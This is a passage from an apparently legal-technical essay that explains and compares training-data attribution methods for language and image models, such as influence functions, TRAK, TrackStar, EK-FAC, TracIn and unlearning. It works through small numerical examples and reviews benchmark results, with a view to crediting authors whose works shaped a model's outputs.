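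The usual way to estimate influence without retraining hides this problem. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain that the method's scores for a group of works add up only because it assumes the model responds linearly to their removal. Removing ten similar works is therefore estimated to have ten times the effect of removing one, but the effects of actual retraining need not add up this way. When they added a correction for each pair of works, the estimates matched the results of retraining more closely on several small models.

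Sums can still be useful for ranking. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested them on simple classifiers by removing groups of related items, from 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data. The sums put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but usually understated the effects. If generative models behave similarly, which these experiments cannot establish, a company could use sums to shortlist authors. It should not compare the sums with a legal threshold, because an author whose true effect is above the threshold might have a sum below it.

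A total near zero is especially hard to interpret. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that it can mean that every item had little effect, or that large effects in opposite directions canceled out. If an illustrator's early drawings made an output much more likely and her later ones made it less likely by about the same amount, her catalog would score about zero even though a few of her drawings mattered a great deal.

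### One output or the whole model

All these scores change again if v measures a model's general ability, such as its average performance over thousands of prompts, instead of the probability of one output. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) calls any single training work "utterly insignificant on the scale of the whole system", but adds that some works may have an outsized influence on particular outputs. A little-known poem could contribute almost nothing to a model's command of English and still account for most of one generated verse. A large archive of routine news reports, by contrast, may improve nearly everything the model writes without strongly influencing any one answer. How much a work's effect on a single output shrinks as the training set grows (attribution decay) is a separate empirical question.

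The right definition therefore depends on the duty. A summary of training data needs no measure of influence because, as *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (2024) notes, disclosing data is not the same as giving credit. Resemblance is enough to answer user questions like those in the Japanese draft code. A label on a model could report how much removing each source would reduce the model's general ability.

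Group removal is the best method for deciding credit on a single output, with each author's works and their copies as the group, followed by a check for redundant authors like Ana and Ben. That check could use the rule for merged fires and credit both. Leave-one-out alone would be a poor choice, since a company could escape the duty by training on more near-duplicates. The Shapley value suits payment because it divides a total and can be added up across many outputs. Wührl and colleagues would let authors, users and companies negotiate the criterion for each field, since novelists may care about style and scientists about claims. That is sensible for voluntary schemes, but a court enforcing a general duty would need one definition set in advance.

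## Calculating the influence of a training work

Group removal takes a new training run for every author whose claim a company wants to test. Even one run is very expensive for a large model, so researchers try to estimate the result from the model they already have. The best-known method is the influence function, which statisticians developed to measure how much a single observation affects a fitted result. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

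### Deriving the influence function

Let L(z, θ) be a model's error on a training item z when its parameters are θ, and let θ* be the parameters with the lowest average error over n training items. Each item has a weight of 1/n in that average. Removing an item cuts its weight to zero, which is hard to analyze directly, so the derivation begins with a much smaller change. It gives z a little extra weight, ε, and looks for the new best parameters, which minimize

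average error over all items + ε × L(z, θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. With ∇ standing for the gradient, this means

∇(average error) + ε × ∇L(z, θ) = 0

When ε is zero, θ* satisfies this equation. When ε is slightly larger, the second term upsets the balance, and the parameters have to move until the first term cancels it. How far they move depends on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average error, which describes how sharply the error curves. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the first term changes by H × Δ. The balance therefore requires H × Δ = −ε × ∇L(z, θ*), or

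Δ = −ε × H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where H⁻¹, the inverse of H, is the matrix counterpart of dividing by H.

The last step carries this shift to the query q, which is the output under investigation. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a lower error means a more likely output. For a small shift, the query's error changes by its own gradient times the shift:

change in L(q) = −ε × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

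The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the two minus signs cancel:

estimated change in L(q) after removing z = (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

With this sign convention, a positive score means that the output would be less likely without the work, so the work supported it. Koh and Liang's score keeps the minus sign because it describes adding weight to a work, so a supportive work has a negative score. An expert's report to a court would have to state which convention it uses. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the removal convention and drops the factor 1/n, which is the same for every work and doesn't affect the ranking. With the factor restored, the score estimates leave-one-out influence. An increase of 0.69 in the error means that the output is half as likely.

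### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and must fit the numbers 1, 2 and 9. Its error on a number x is half the squared distance, ½(θ − x)². The best fit is the mean, θ = 4. The three gradients, θ − x, are then 3, 2 and −5, which add up to zero. The Hessian is 1.

Retraining without the 9 gives a fit of 1.5, a change of −2.5. The influence function estimates the change as (1/3) × (−5) = −1.67. This estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all three errors, although only two remain once the 9 is removed. Dividing the estimate by the remaining two-thirds gives exactly −2.5. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a formula for a simple classifier that contains the same kind of correction, but its own method omits the correction because it made little difference in the paper's experiments.

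The correction matters less as the training set grows. For the mean of a million numbers, the estimated effect of removing one is too small by one part in a million. But the correction still matters for large groups, because the estimated effect of removing a quarter of the numbers is a quarter too small. This is probably one reason summed scores usually understated the effect of a group in the classifier experiments described earlier.

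For a query at 1, the error is ½ × 3² = 4.5 before the removal and ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 after it. The influence function predicts a change of (1/3) × 3 × (−5) = −5, which would leave an impossible error of −0.5, since half a squared distance cannot be negative. This happens because the estimate follows a straight line, while the true error curve flattens out as θ approaches 1. Recalculating the error at the estimated parameter, 2.33, gives a more sensible 0.89. The formula correctly shows that the 9 made the model worse at this query, but it gets the size of the effect wrong.

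### Shortcuts around the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion rows and a billion columns. At two bytes per entry, it would fill about two billion gigabytes. Inverting it would take roughly 10²⁷ operations, or about thirty years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second.

Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian. A program can multiply it by a list of numbers with about as much computation as a gradient takes, and by repeating this it can get closer and closer to H⁻¹∇L(q). It runs this process once for each query and then needs only one gradient and one multiplication for each training item. But Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that accurate results often take thousands of repetitions, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less computation.

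**Gradient similarity** compares the two gradients directly, without the Hessian, which can change the ranking. For example, a model might have one parameter that affects almost every picture, with curvature 10, and another that affects only lanterns, with curvature 0.1. If a query has gradient (1, 1), a horse photograph (2, 0) and a lantern drawing (0, 0.5), gradient similarity scores the horse 2 and the lantern 0.5. Dividing by the curvature changes the scores to 0.2 and 5, because thousands of other pictures would keep the first parameter about the same if the horse were missing, while few others affect the second. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang found that without the Hessian, every training image with the query's label looked helpful, although many were harmful.

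Most of the methods below also compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. The product of two compressed gradients stays close to the product of the originals, so a company can store one short list per work and reuse it for every output.

**TRAK** treats the network, near its final parameters, as a logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians have a good formula for estimating the effect of removing a training example. The classifier's inputs are the compressed gradients. The curvature matrix is computed from the same gradients, so the matrix is small enough to invert. Park and colleagues then average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and set the smallest scores to zero. Averaging smooths out chance differences between training runs. It also helps with duplicates like Ana's and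 Ben's foxes, since some of the models will have been trained on only one of them. Training the additional models takes the most computation, though Park and colleagues also allow the use of checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces **TrackStar**, a method designed to search an entire training collection. It divides every entry of a gradient by its typical size, so that a few unusually large entries don't dominate, and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. It then corrects for curvature much as TRAK does, but mixes in gradients from the queries to reduce the weight of features that all the queries share, such as a common sentence template. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to compare queries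 with all 365 million passages in the training collection of a model with 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, the stored gradients would take up about 48,000 gigabytes, compared with nearly six billion uncompressed.

The scaling makes the scores less useful in law. A TrackStar score lies between −1 and 1 and no longer estimates how much the output's probability would change, so it can rank works but not show whether the top one had much influence. The outputs being examined also contribute to the curvature matrix, so a work's score for one output may depend on which other outputs the company examines with it.

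**K-FAC** (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) keeps more of the Hessian's structure. It replaces the Hessian with a close relative, the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature, and it ignores interactions between the network's layers. Within a layer, the gradient is the product of the signal coming in and the error signal coming back. K-FAC assumes that these signals vary independently, so it can describe the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for each signal. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million, and inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the large one.

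The independence assumption is only roughly true. **EK-FAC** therefore keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the data. Grosse and colleagues used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They calculated influence through only some of each model's layers and searched only a fraction of its training text. They also compressed the query gradients so that they could compute each training gradient once and use it for dozens of queries.

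Such details can affect who gets credit. In a small comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked candidate sentences almost identically when the researchers stored compressed training gradients. Sharing gradients among queries, as Grosse and colleagues did, gave different rankings, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.75. A statute that required "EK-FAC scores" would leave a company considerable freedom in how it calculated them.

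The choice of error function also affects the scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual function shrinks the gradient of any token the model already predicts with confidence. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only a hundredth of what it would be with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A passage may therefore get a low score because the model has learned it thoroughly. Standard methods also average over a whole document, although the evidence for a fact may be in a few of its words. In the paper's tests, using log-odds and keeping only each document's highest-scoring tokens recovered many more of the right documents.

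### Following the training run

The influence function uses only the finished model, so it does not account for when the training program used a work or for the separate stages in which companies now train their models. Several other methods reconstruct a work's effect from the training run.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced the simplest, **TracIn**. It adds up how much the query's error fell each time the program trained on the work:

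TracIn(z, q) = sum, over the steps that used z, of ηₜ × ∇L(q, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ)

where ηₜ is the length of step t and θₜ the parameters at that moment. Suppose the one-parameter model stands at 4 and takes a step of length 0.1 on the number 2. The fit moves to 3.8. For the query at 1, TracIn predicts that the error will fall by 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, and it actually falls by 0.58.

In practice, the program calculates these products only at saved checkpoints and assumes that training used every item once between checkpoints. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the ideal version unrealistic because it requires training on one item at a time with the simplest form of gradient descent. TracIn also doesn't estimate what would have happened without the work. Without it, all the later training steps would have started from different parameters, and they might have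 partly made up for its absence.

Unrolling methods account for those later steps. For each one, they multiply the shift that a work caused in the parameters by (I − ηₜHₜ), where I is the identity matrix, ηₜ is the step length and Hₜ is the curvature at that step. In the one-parameter model with steps of length 0.1, each later step on the full data shrinks the shift by a tenth. After 20 steps, 12 percent remains, but TracIn would still count the original effect in full.

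Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every training step, which is far too much to store for a large model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents **SOURCE**, a method that divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that gradients and curvature stay roughly steady within each. SOURCE therefore needs only a few checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments). Because a segment can correspond to a stage of training, SOURCE can estimate the effect of a novel that a company used in the main training run but not in later training for conversation.

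**MAGIC**, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, works backward through the whole training run to calculate exactly how the output would respond to a small change in each item's weight. It requires a run the company can repeat step for step and a separate backward pass for every output. Sindlinger and colleagues expected MAGIC and SOURCE to come closer to leave-one-out influence, but left both out of their comparison because neither scales well to many queries.

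Reconstructing a training run introduces its own errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers almost always use AdamW, a refinement that keeps running averages of past gradients. Accounting for AdamW brought the scores closer to the effects of actually removing training data in all four settings they tested. The remaining error grew with the size of the steps and the number of steps left in the run, so the estimates are least reliable for works used early in training.

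### Unlearning the output

Researchers can also make a copy of the model unlearn the output, then check which training works the copy handles worse than before. This reverses the experiment of removing a training work and checking the output.

The influence formula shows why this might work. The Hessian is symmetric, so ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) equals ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q). For very small changes, a work's effect on the output is therefore the same as the output's effect on the work. The two effects can differ under actual unlearning, which makes larger changes. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the method does not establish causation, and relies on earlier experiments in which the two effects were correlated.

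Their procedure for image models raises the error on the generated picture while it continues to train on the original data, so that the copy doesn't forget everything else. It stops when the error on the picture is close to that of an untrained model. It then compares each training picture's error in the original model (L₁) and in the altered copy (L₂), using the same random noise for both:

score = (L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁), averaged over 100 samples of noise

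The division prevents pictures with large errors from dominating. A rise in error from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.09.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do something similar for text in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They make two copies of the model, train one away from the output and the other toward it, and rank training texts by how much the two copies' errors on each text differ. But they ignore the sign of the difference, so a text that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that supported it. A company that used this ranking for credits might therefore name an author whose work had pushed the model away from the output. Murata and colleagues' GUDA also relies on unlearning, but it unlearns a group of training works instead of the output.

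### Cost, storage and access

All these methods require the model's weights and either its training data or gradients saved from that data. The table lists the other main requirements.

| Method | Calculated once | Calculated for each new output | Additional records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | A compressed gradient for every work | One gradient, compared with all the stored ones | None |
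| TRAK | The same, for several models | The same, for each model | Several trained models or checkpoints |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients and a small curvature matrix | One gradient, compared with all the stored ones | Typical gradient sizes from training |
| EK-FAC, as Grosse and colleagues used it | Two passes over data to measure curvature | New gradients for all candidate works, shared by a batch of outputs | None |
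| TracIn | Gradients at every checkpoint | A gradient at every checkpoint | Checkpoints and step lengths |
| SOURCE | Curvature at a few checkpoints | Gradients at those checkpoints | Checkpoints and step lengths |
| MAGIC | Nothing | A backward pass through the whole run | A run that can be repeated exactly |
| Unlearning the output | Little or nothing | A short training run, then the error on every candidate work | None |

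If a company has to credit authors on millions of outputs, the computation needed for each new output matters most, which favors stored gradients. Unlearning is better suited to a single dispute. Calculating the model's error on a work takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so checking a whole text collection once takes about a third of the computation of a training pass over it. Testing a shortlist of candidates would take much less.

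An author outside the company cannot run any of these methods alone. Even developers that publish a model's weights often keep the training data private. Checkpoints and the order of the data are impossible to recover if nobody saved them, so a law that relied on TracIn, SOURCE or MAGIC would have to require companies to keep these records from the start of training.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

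The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum and that the Hessian had an inverse. Both assumptions usually fail for neural networks. Developers stop training early to save money or to prevent the model from fitting its data too closely, so the gradients don't balance. Large networks also have many equally good sets of parameters. Suppose the model for 1, 2 and 9 fitted them with the sum of two parameters, a + b. Any pair that adds up to 4 would do equally well. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the error, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The Hessian is then singular, meaning it has no inverse, and the formula would have to divide by zero.

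The standard remedy, damping, adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. The choice of λ can change the ranking. In the example of the horse and the lantern, the lantern leads by 0.45 to 0.18 when λ is 1. The horse leads when λ is 100, because heavy damping turns the formula into gradient similarity.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the damped formula estimates. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It starts from the trained model and finds the parameters that minimize

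average change in predictions on the training data − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × squared distance from the trained parameters

The middle term makes the model worse at the work. The other two keep its predictions and parameters close to what they were. The result is an altered version of the finished model, and it may be quite different from a model that was never trained on the work.

Without damping, the PBRF for removing the 9 is 1.5, the same value that retraining gives. With λ = 1 it is 3, because the last term keeps the parameter closer to its trained value. The damped influence function gives 3.17, which is a good estimate of the damped PBRF but a poor estimate of the result of retraining.

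Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. They removed 20 random items, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in error with the actual ones. The estimates' correlations with the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlations with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Each figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 items, but the gap is large. For logistic regression, which meets the formula's assumptions, the estimates agreed well with retraining.

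Bae and colleagues found that most of the disagreement arose because retraining starts from scratch, damping holds the parameters back, and a model that had not finished training learns more when training resumes. The straight-line approximation and the imperfect handling of the Hessian contributed much less. They conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually have in mind. They consider the PBRF good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabeled training items.

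That defense is less convincing for a duty to credit authors. The but-for test concerns a model that never learned from the work, and better approximations of the Hessian would not bring the PBRF any closer to that model. Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC scores against the PBRF, not against retraining, and they expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations inside a model during training. A legislature could define influence as the PBRF, which companies could then estimate fairly well. But if a model learned the basics of drawing animals from an illustrator's work early in training, she might get a low score, because the finished model could lose its fit to her drawings and still draw the fox.

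## Testing influence scores on language models

Researchers can check influence scores only indirectly. They retrain the model and see what changes, or they train it on information whose source they already know. In experiments so far, the same method can find nearly all the right documents in one case and almost none in another, and an ordinary search formula sometimes does better than any method that uses the model itself.

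### How researchers check a score

The most thorough check is the **linear datamodeling score**. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of its data and measure the probability of the output each time. They also add up the influence scores of the items in each subset, which gives a prediction. The test result is the rank correlation, over all the subsets, between

sum of the scores of the items in S, and the measured value of the output after training on S

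The correlations of 0.366 and 0.410 for generated music came from a test of this kind. A correlation of 1 is not always possible, because the combined influence of several works is not always the sum of their separate influences. If either Ana's or Ben's fox drawing is enough by itself, the output has a value of 1 with both drawings, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. If each drawing has a score of ½, the predicted values are 1 with both, ½ with either alone and 0 with neither. The rank correlation is then 0.82, and no other pair of scores gives a higher one.

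This test needs hundreds of training runs, which Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, consider infeasible for all but fairly small language models. A less demanding test removes only the highest-scoring items, retrains the model, and measures how much less likely the output becomes. This tests the items whose authors would be credited, but only as a group. If removing 100 documents makes an output much less likely, three of them may account for the whole effect, and a company that credited all 100 would be wrong about the other 97.

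Researchers can avoid full retraining by giving the finished model one extra training step on the top-ranked items. They then calculate

change = |probability after − probability before| ÷ probability before

This takes seconds or minutes, but it measures what the model can learn from a text rather than what it did learn from it in training. A passage the developer never used could therefore get a high score.

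The remaining approach is to create a test with a known right answer. Researchers teach the model a fact that appears only in certain documents, then check how highly the method ranks those documents. Suppose 50 documents state the fact and 6 of them are in the top ten. Precision at 10, the share of the top ten that is correct, is 60 percent. Recall, the share of all correct documents that the method finds, is 12 percent if the search stops at ten.

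Most of these studies include BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. With the usual settings, each shared word adds

rarity of the word × 2.5f ÷ [f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × document length ÷ average length)]

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the document. In a document of average length, one occurrence counts 1 and ten count about 2.2, so repetition helps only a little. BM25 ignores the model completely. It would produce the same ranking if the developer had never trained on any of the documents, so its results show how far a test can be passed by matching words.

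Berdoz and colleagues used the extra-training test on a small model trained on Wikipedia. One training step on the passage that BM25 ranked first changed the output's probability by 159 percent on average, compared with 134 percent for their own unlearning-based method, 4 percent for TrackStar and 2 percent for a random passage. On a model trained on literary texts, their method did much better than BM25, especially with longer lists of passages. They also retrained without the top-ranked passages, though for only four outputs, and removing their own method's choices did the most damage. Their method works by training the model toward and away from the output, so the extra-training test probably favors it.

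### Grammar and facts in models trained from scratch

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most careful test of influence functions on a language model's main training data. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained two models, one on a full collection of text and one on the same collection without the sentences that had the property. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", they had good evidence that it had learned this preference from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the removed sentences an influence method ranked in its top ten.

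They repeated this on collections from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, using the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 model. For facts, they removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. They also trained a separate model on Wikipedia, because the main collection supported only 601 of the 7,731 facts on their list. The table gives the results for the largest models. The accuracy columns show how often the models chose correctly before and after the removal. Guessing would give 50 percent on the grammar questions.

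| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, sentences removed | Best precision at 10 | BM25 compared with the best influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% | Worse |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | At most 51% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | At most 51% | About equal |
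| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75% | 50% | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Facts, main collection | 19% | 15% | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. Even TrackStar's ten top-ranked sentences included six or seven that did not contain the fact. Many of these were related to the question in some other way, so they may have had an influence, but they would be poor grounds for telling a reader where the fact came from.

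The comparison with BM25 depends heavily on how Sindlinger and colleagues calculated the scores. For each training sentence, they subtracted its influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so the subtraction turns BM25 into a search for "himself", which is exactly what scores well on the test. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" likewise turns it into a search for "France", whether or not the sentence mentions Paris. BM25 did substantially better on facts without the subtraction, so its poor result on facts with the subtraction is weak evidence of how well it would find a fact's source in practice.

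Someone investigating a real output cannot do this subtraction, because a generated poem has no almost identical wrong version. For two of the grammatical patterns and for facts, the influence methods gave similar rankings without the subtraction. But their results on the reflexives ("himself") and the "anymore" sentences depended on it, so the figures for those patterns overstate how well the methods would work in a dispute over credit.

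The results for facts also rest on fewer cases than the long list suggests. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, and just 52 facts in the main collection and 261 in Wikipedia passed the check that the model had learned them from those sentences. The team searched only a sample of about five million sentences. They also trained with only one random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, so a run with a different seed might have ranked the sentences differently.

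### Invented facts, repeated facts and decoys

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem with real facts by using invented ones. They added new symbols to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it further on documents about imaginary functions. For example, a function might return the same symbol for every number. Since the symbols were new, the model could only have learned what the functions did from these documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. The questions used a phrase that the team had banned from the documents, so the model could not answer by completing a memorized sentence.

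With 50 functions and one document about each, TRAK found the right document 88 percent of the time. With 50 documents about each function, it put only 7 percent of the right ones in its top 50, compared with 2 percent for a random ranking. EK-FAC found 70 percent of the right documents with one per function, 74 percent with five, 37 percent with 30 and 45 percent with 50. The other gradient-based methods never found more than 35 percent. BM25 found them all, because the function's name appeared in both the question and the documents.

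Compression caused part of TRAK's drop in recall. The standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and when the team kept about 127,000, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. The team also ran TRAK on one model at a time, whereas Park and colleagues average over several. And it kept the total amount of training roughly constant, so the model trained on a lone document 200 times but on each of 50 documents only four times. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of having many sources from the effect of training on each one less often. In ordinary training data, though, a well-known fact usually has many sources, each making up a small share of the training on that fact, so the result still suggests that TRAK could miss many of them.

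Recall can also depend on the number of facts a model learns, which is many millions for a commercial model. With ten documents per function, EK-FAC's recall was 0.67 for 50 functions and 0.22 for 100.

The team then added decoys, single lines that copied the question's form and ended in the right answer but concerned a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to zero. EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06, while BM25's was still 0.96. Yu and colleagues count every decoy in the top ranks as an error, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the documents that state the fact. But a decoy might have made the answer more likely, since it trained the model to produce that symbol after a question in that form. The test therefore cannot distinguish a bad method from one that detected this effect.

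In a second, harder task, the documents taught rules such as "suitcases with a red strap go to the Birch queue", and the questions asked about a valise with a new combination of features. No gradient-based method had a recall above 0.32. BM25 again found all the relevant documents, because the questions and documents shared words such as "red strap".

### Why a different loss and fewer tokens help

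Yu and colleagues then made the two changes from the last section, using log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. A small example with invented numbers shows why both were needed.

Suppose a document has 240 tokens. Four of them state the answer, and each contributes 1 to the log-odds score, while the rest contribute nothing. The model has learned this document well and gives those four tokens a probability of 0.99. A decoy has 12 tokens, one of which contributes 0.5, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.8. The usual error function multiplies each contribution by one minus the token's probability, which is 0.01 for the document and 0.2 for the decoy. Averaging over tokens then divides the document's total by 240 and the decoy's by 12.

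| How the tokens are scored | Score of the document | Score of the decoy | Actual recall of gradient similarity in one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual error, all tokens | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| Usual error, top ten tokens | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.35 |
| Log-odds, top ten tokens | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The decoy scores higher than the document in the first three rows, although the document contains eight times as much evidence. Using log-odds removes the penalty on documents the model has learned well, and using only the top ten tokens removes the penalty on long documents. The last column gives the recall the team measured with 50 documents per function and an equal number of decoys. Each change alone improved recall somewhat, and with both, the team found every document.

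Across six methods and all three sets of documents, the two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for gradient similarity. TrackStar still reached only 0.13 with decoys, probably because it scales every gradient to the same length and so favors short texts in another way. On the rules about luggage, EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55. The researchers could also check their choice of ten against known answers, which a company examining a real output would not have.

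### Ordinary text, and two meanings of "source"

To check whether the repair worked outside their own documents, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, an older test made from sentences in encyclopedia abstracts. They trained a model with 300 million parameters to fill in missing words, then picked 50 facts it had learned. The test's creators had already marked the training examples that state each fact, 11,522 in all. The team removed the same number of examples according to each method's ranking and retrained the model.

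| What the team removed | Share of the marked examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices, usual version | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK's choices, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC's choices, usual version | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC's choices, log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| Gradient similarity's choices, usual version | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient similarity's choices, log-odds | 17% | 22 |
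| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 |
| All the marked examples | 100% | 9 |

The change to log-odds carried over well, improving all three methods. Also selecting the top ten tokens made little difference, raising or lowering the result by at most six points. Selection probably helps most when the evidence is in a few words of a long document, but these training examples were single sentences.

More surprisingly, the last two rows show that removing every example that states the facts hardly hurt the model, while removing the examples EK-FAC picked, most of which do not state them, cut its accuracy roughly in half. Some of that was general damage, since accuracy on other facts of the same kind fell by up to 15 points, but accuracy on the chosen facts fell about three times as much. The model seems to have relied on a wide range of sentences, and it could often recover a fact without the ones that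 stated it.

So a test that counts how many fact-stating documents a method finds does not measure counterfactual influence. BM25 is better at finding where a fact is written down, while EK-FAC with log-odds is better at finding the documents the model's output depended on. If a law required companies to name "sources" without saying which kind it meant, they could use a search engine, which would be more accurate if "source" meant a document that states the fact.

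BM25's advantage also depends on shared wording. Jiao and colleagues trained models on passages in which they had replaced some names, such as Microsoft with Google, so that the passages shared fewer words with the questions. On a model with 8 billion parameters, BM25 then put 31 percent of the relevant passages in its top 50. Gradient similarity reached 63 percent when the gradients were scaled to equal length. Without that scaling it reached 23 percent, less than BM25. A method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts, and is not meant to estimate cause, did as well as the best gradient method on this measure.

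No method was best in every test Jiao and colleagues ran. In one, they hid fewer than 100 toxic conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well each method found them. Most influence methods did much worse when the harmless set included polite refusals of toxic requests. On one small model, EK-FAC's average precision fell from 0.57 to 0.31, while a classifier built to detect toxic text stayed above 0.81. The influence methods often flagged the refusals as toxic conversations because the two looked alike. A parody and the novel it mocks could present the same difficulty if the novelist's claim depended on which of them had shaped an output.

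### One training run or the average of many

Chance makes every training run different, so a novel's influence in the run that produced a model can differ from its average influence if the company reshuffled the data and retrained many times. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that researchers often confuse the two. Works that come late in training tend to have more influence, so a novel that happened to come near the end could matter a great deal in that run but little on average. TRAK is designed to estimate the average influence, and MAGIC the influence in a particular run.

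Credit for an output depends on the particular training run that produced the model. *MAGIC* (2025) shows why influence in a single run is harder to determine than average influence across runs. Perfect answers for every run could be averaged, but the average alone would not reveal what happened in any one of them.

Yu and colleagues measured how much a model's answers vary by chance. They picked 50 facts that their first model answered correctly, then retrained it on the same data with eight other random seeds. On average, the retrained models answered only 86 percent of them correctly. If a researcher removed an author's sentences, retrained once and saw accuracy fall by 14 points, chance alone could therefore explain the fall. To account for this, the team compared each model retrained without some of the data with one trained on all the data using the same seed.

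The scores can also vary with the order of the training data. With ten documents per invented function, EK-FAC's recall hardly changed between orderings. But with decoys and log-odds, the wider version of TRAK had an average recall of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.32 over three orderings, so it found most of the documents in some runs and almost none in others. Averaging over several models, as TRAK's designers intended, would probably make it steadier, but would also make the scores less relevant to the question about one particular model.

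Larger models may be less sensitive to the random seed used in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions grew apart during part of training, then slowly came back together only in the larger models. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry content. This is discouraging for credit, since authors often suspect that their work was used because they recognize an unusual name or phrase. However, the study compared the models' predictions, not influence scores.

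Scores can be consistent but inaccurate. *DataDignity* (2026) tested a program trained to match outputs with their source documents on language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Retraining the program with three random seeds usually changed its recall at 10 (the share of source documents it ranked in its top 10) by less than 1.5 percentage points. But recall was about 77 percent on plain questions and only 14 to 22 percent on indirect ones, so each retrained version missed most of the sources of indirect answers.

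When researchers fix every chance element, influence becomes much easier to predict. If mᵢ is the rate at which the output's value changes with the weight of training item i, MAGIC predicts that removing a group G will cause this change:

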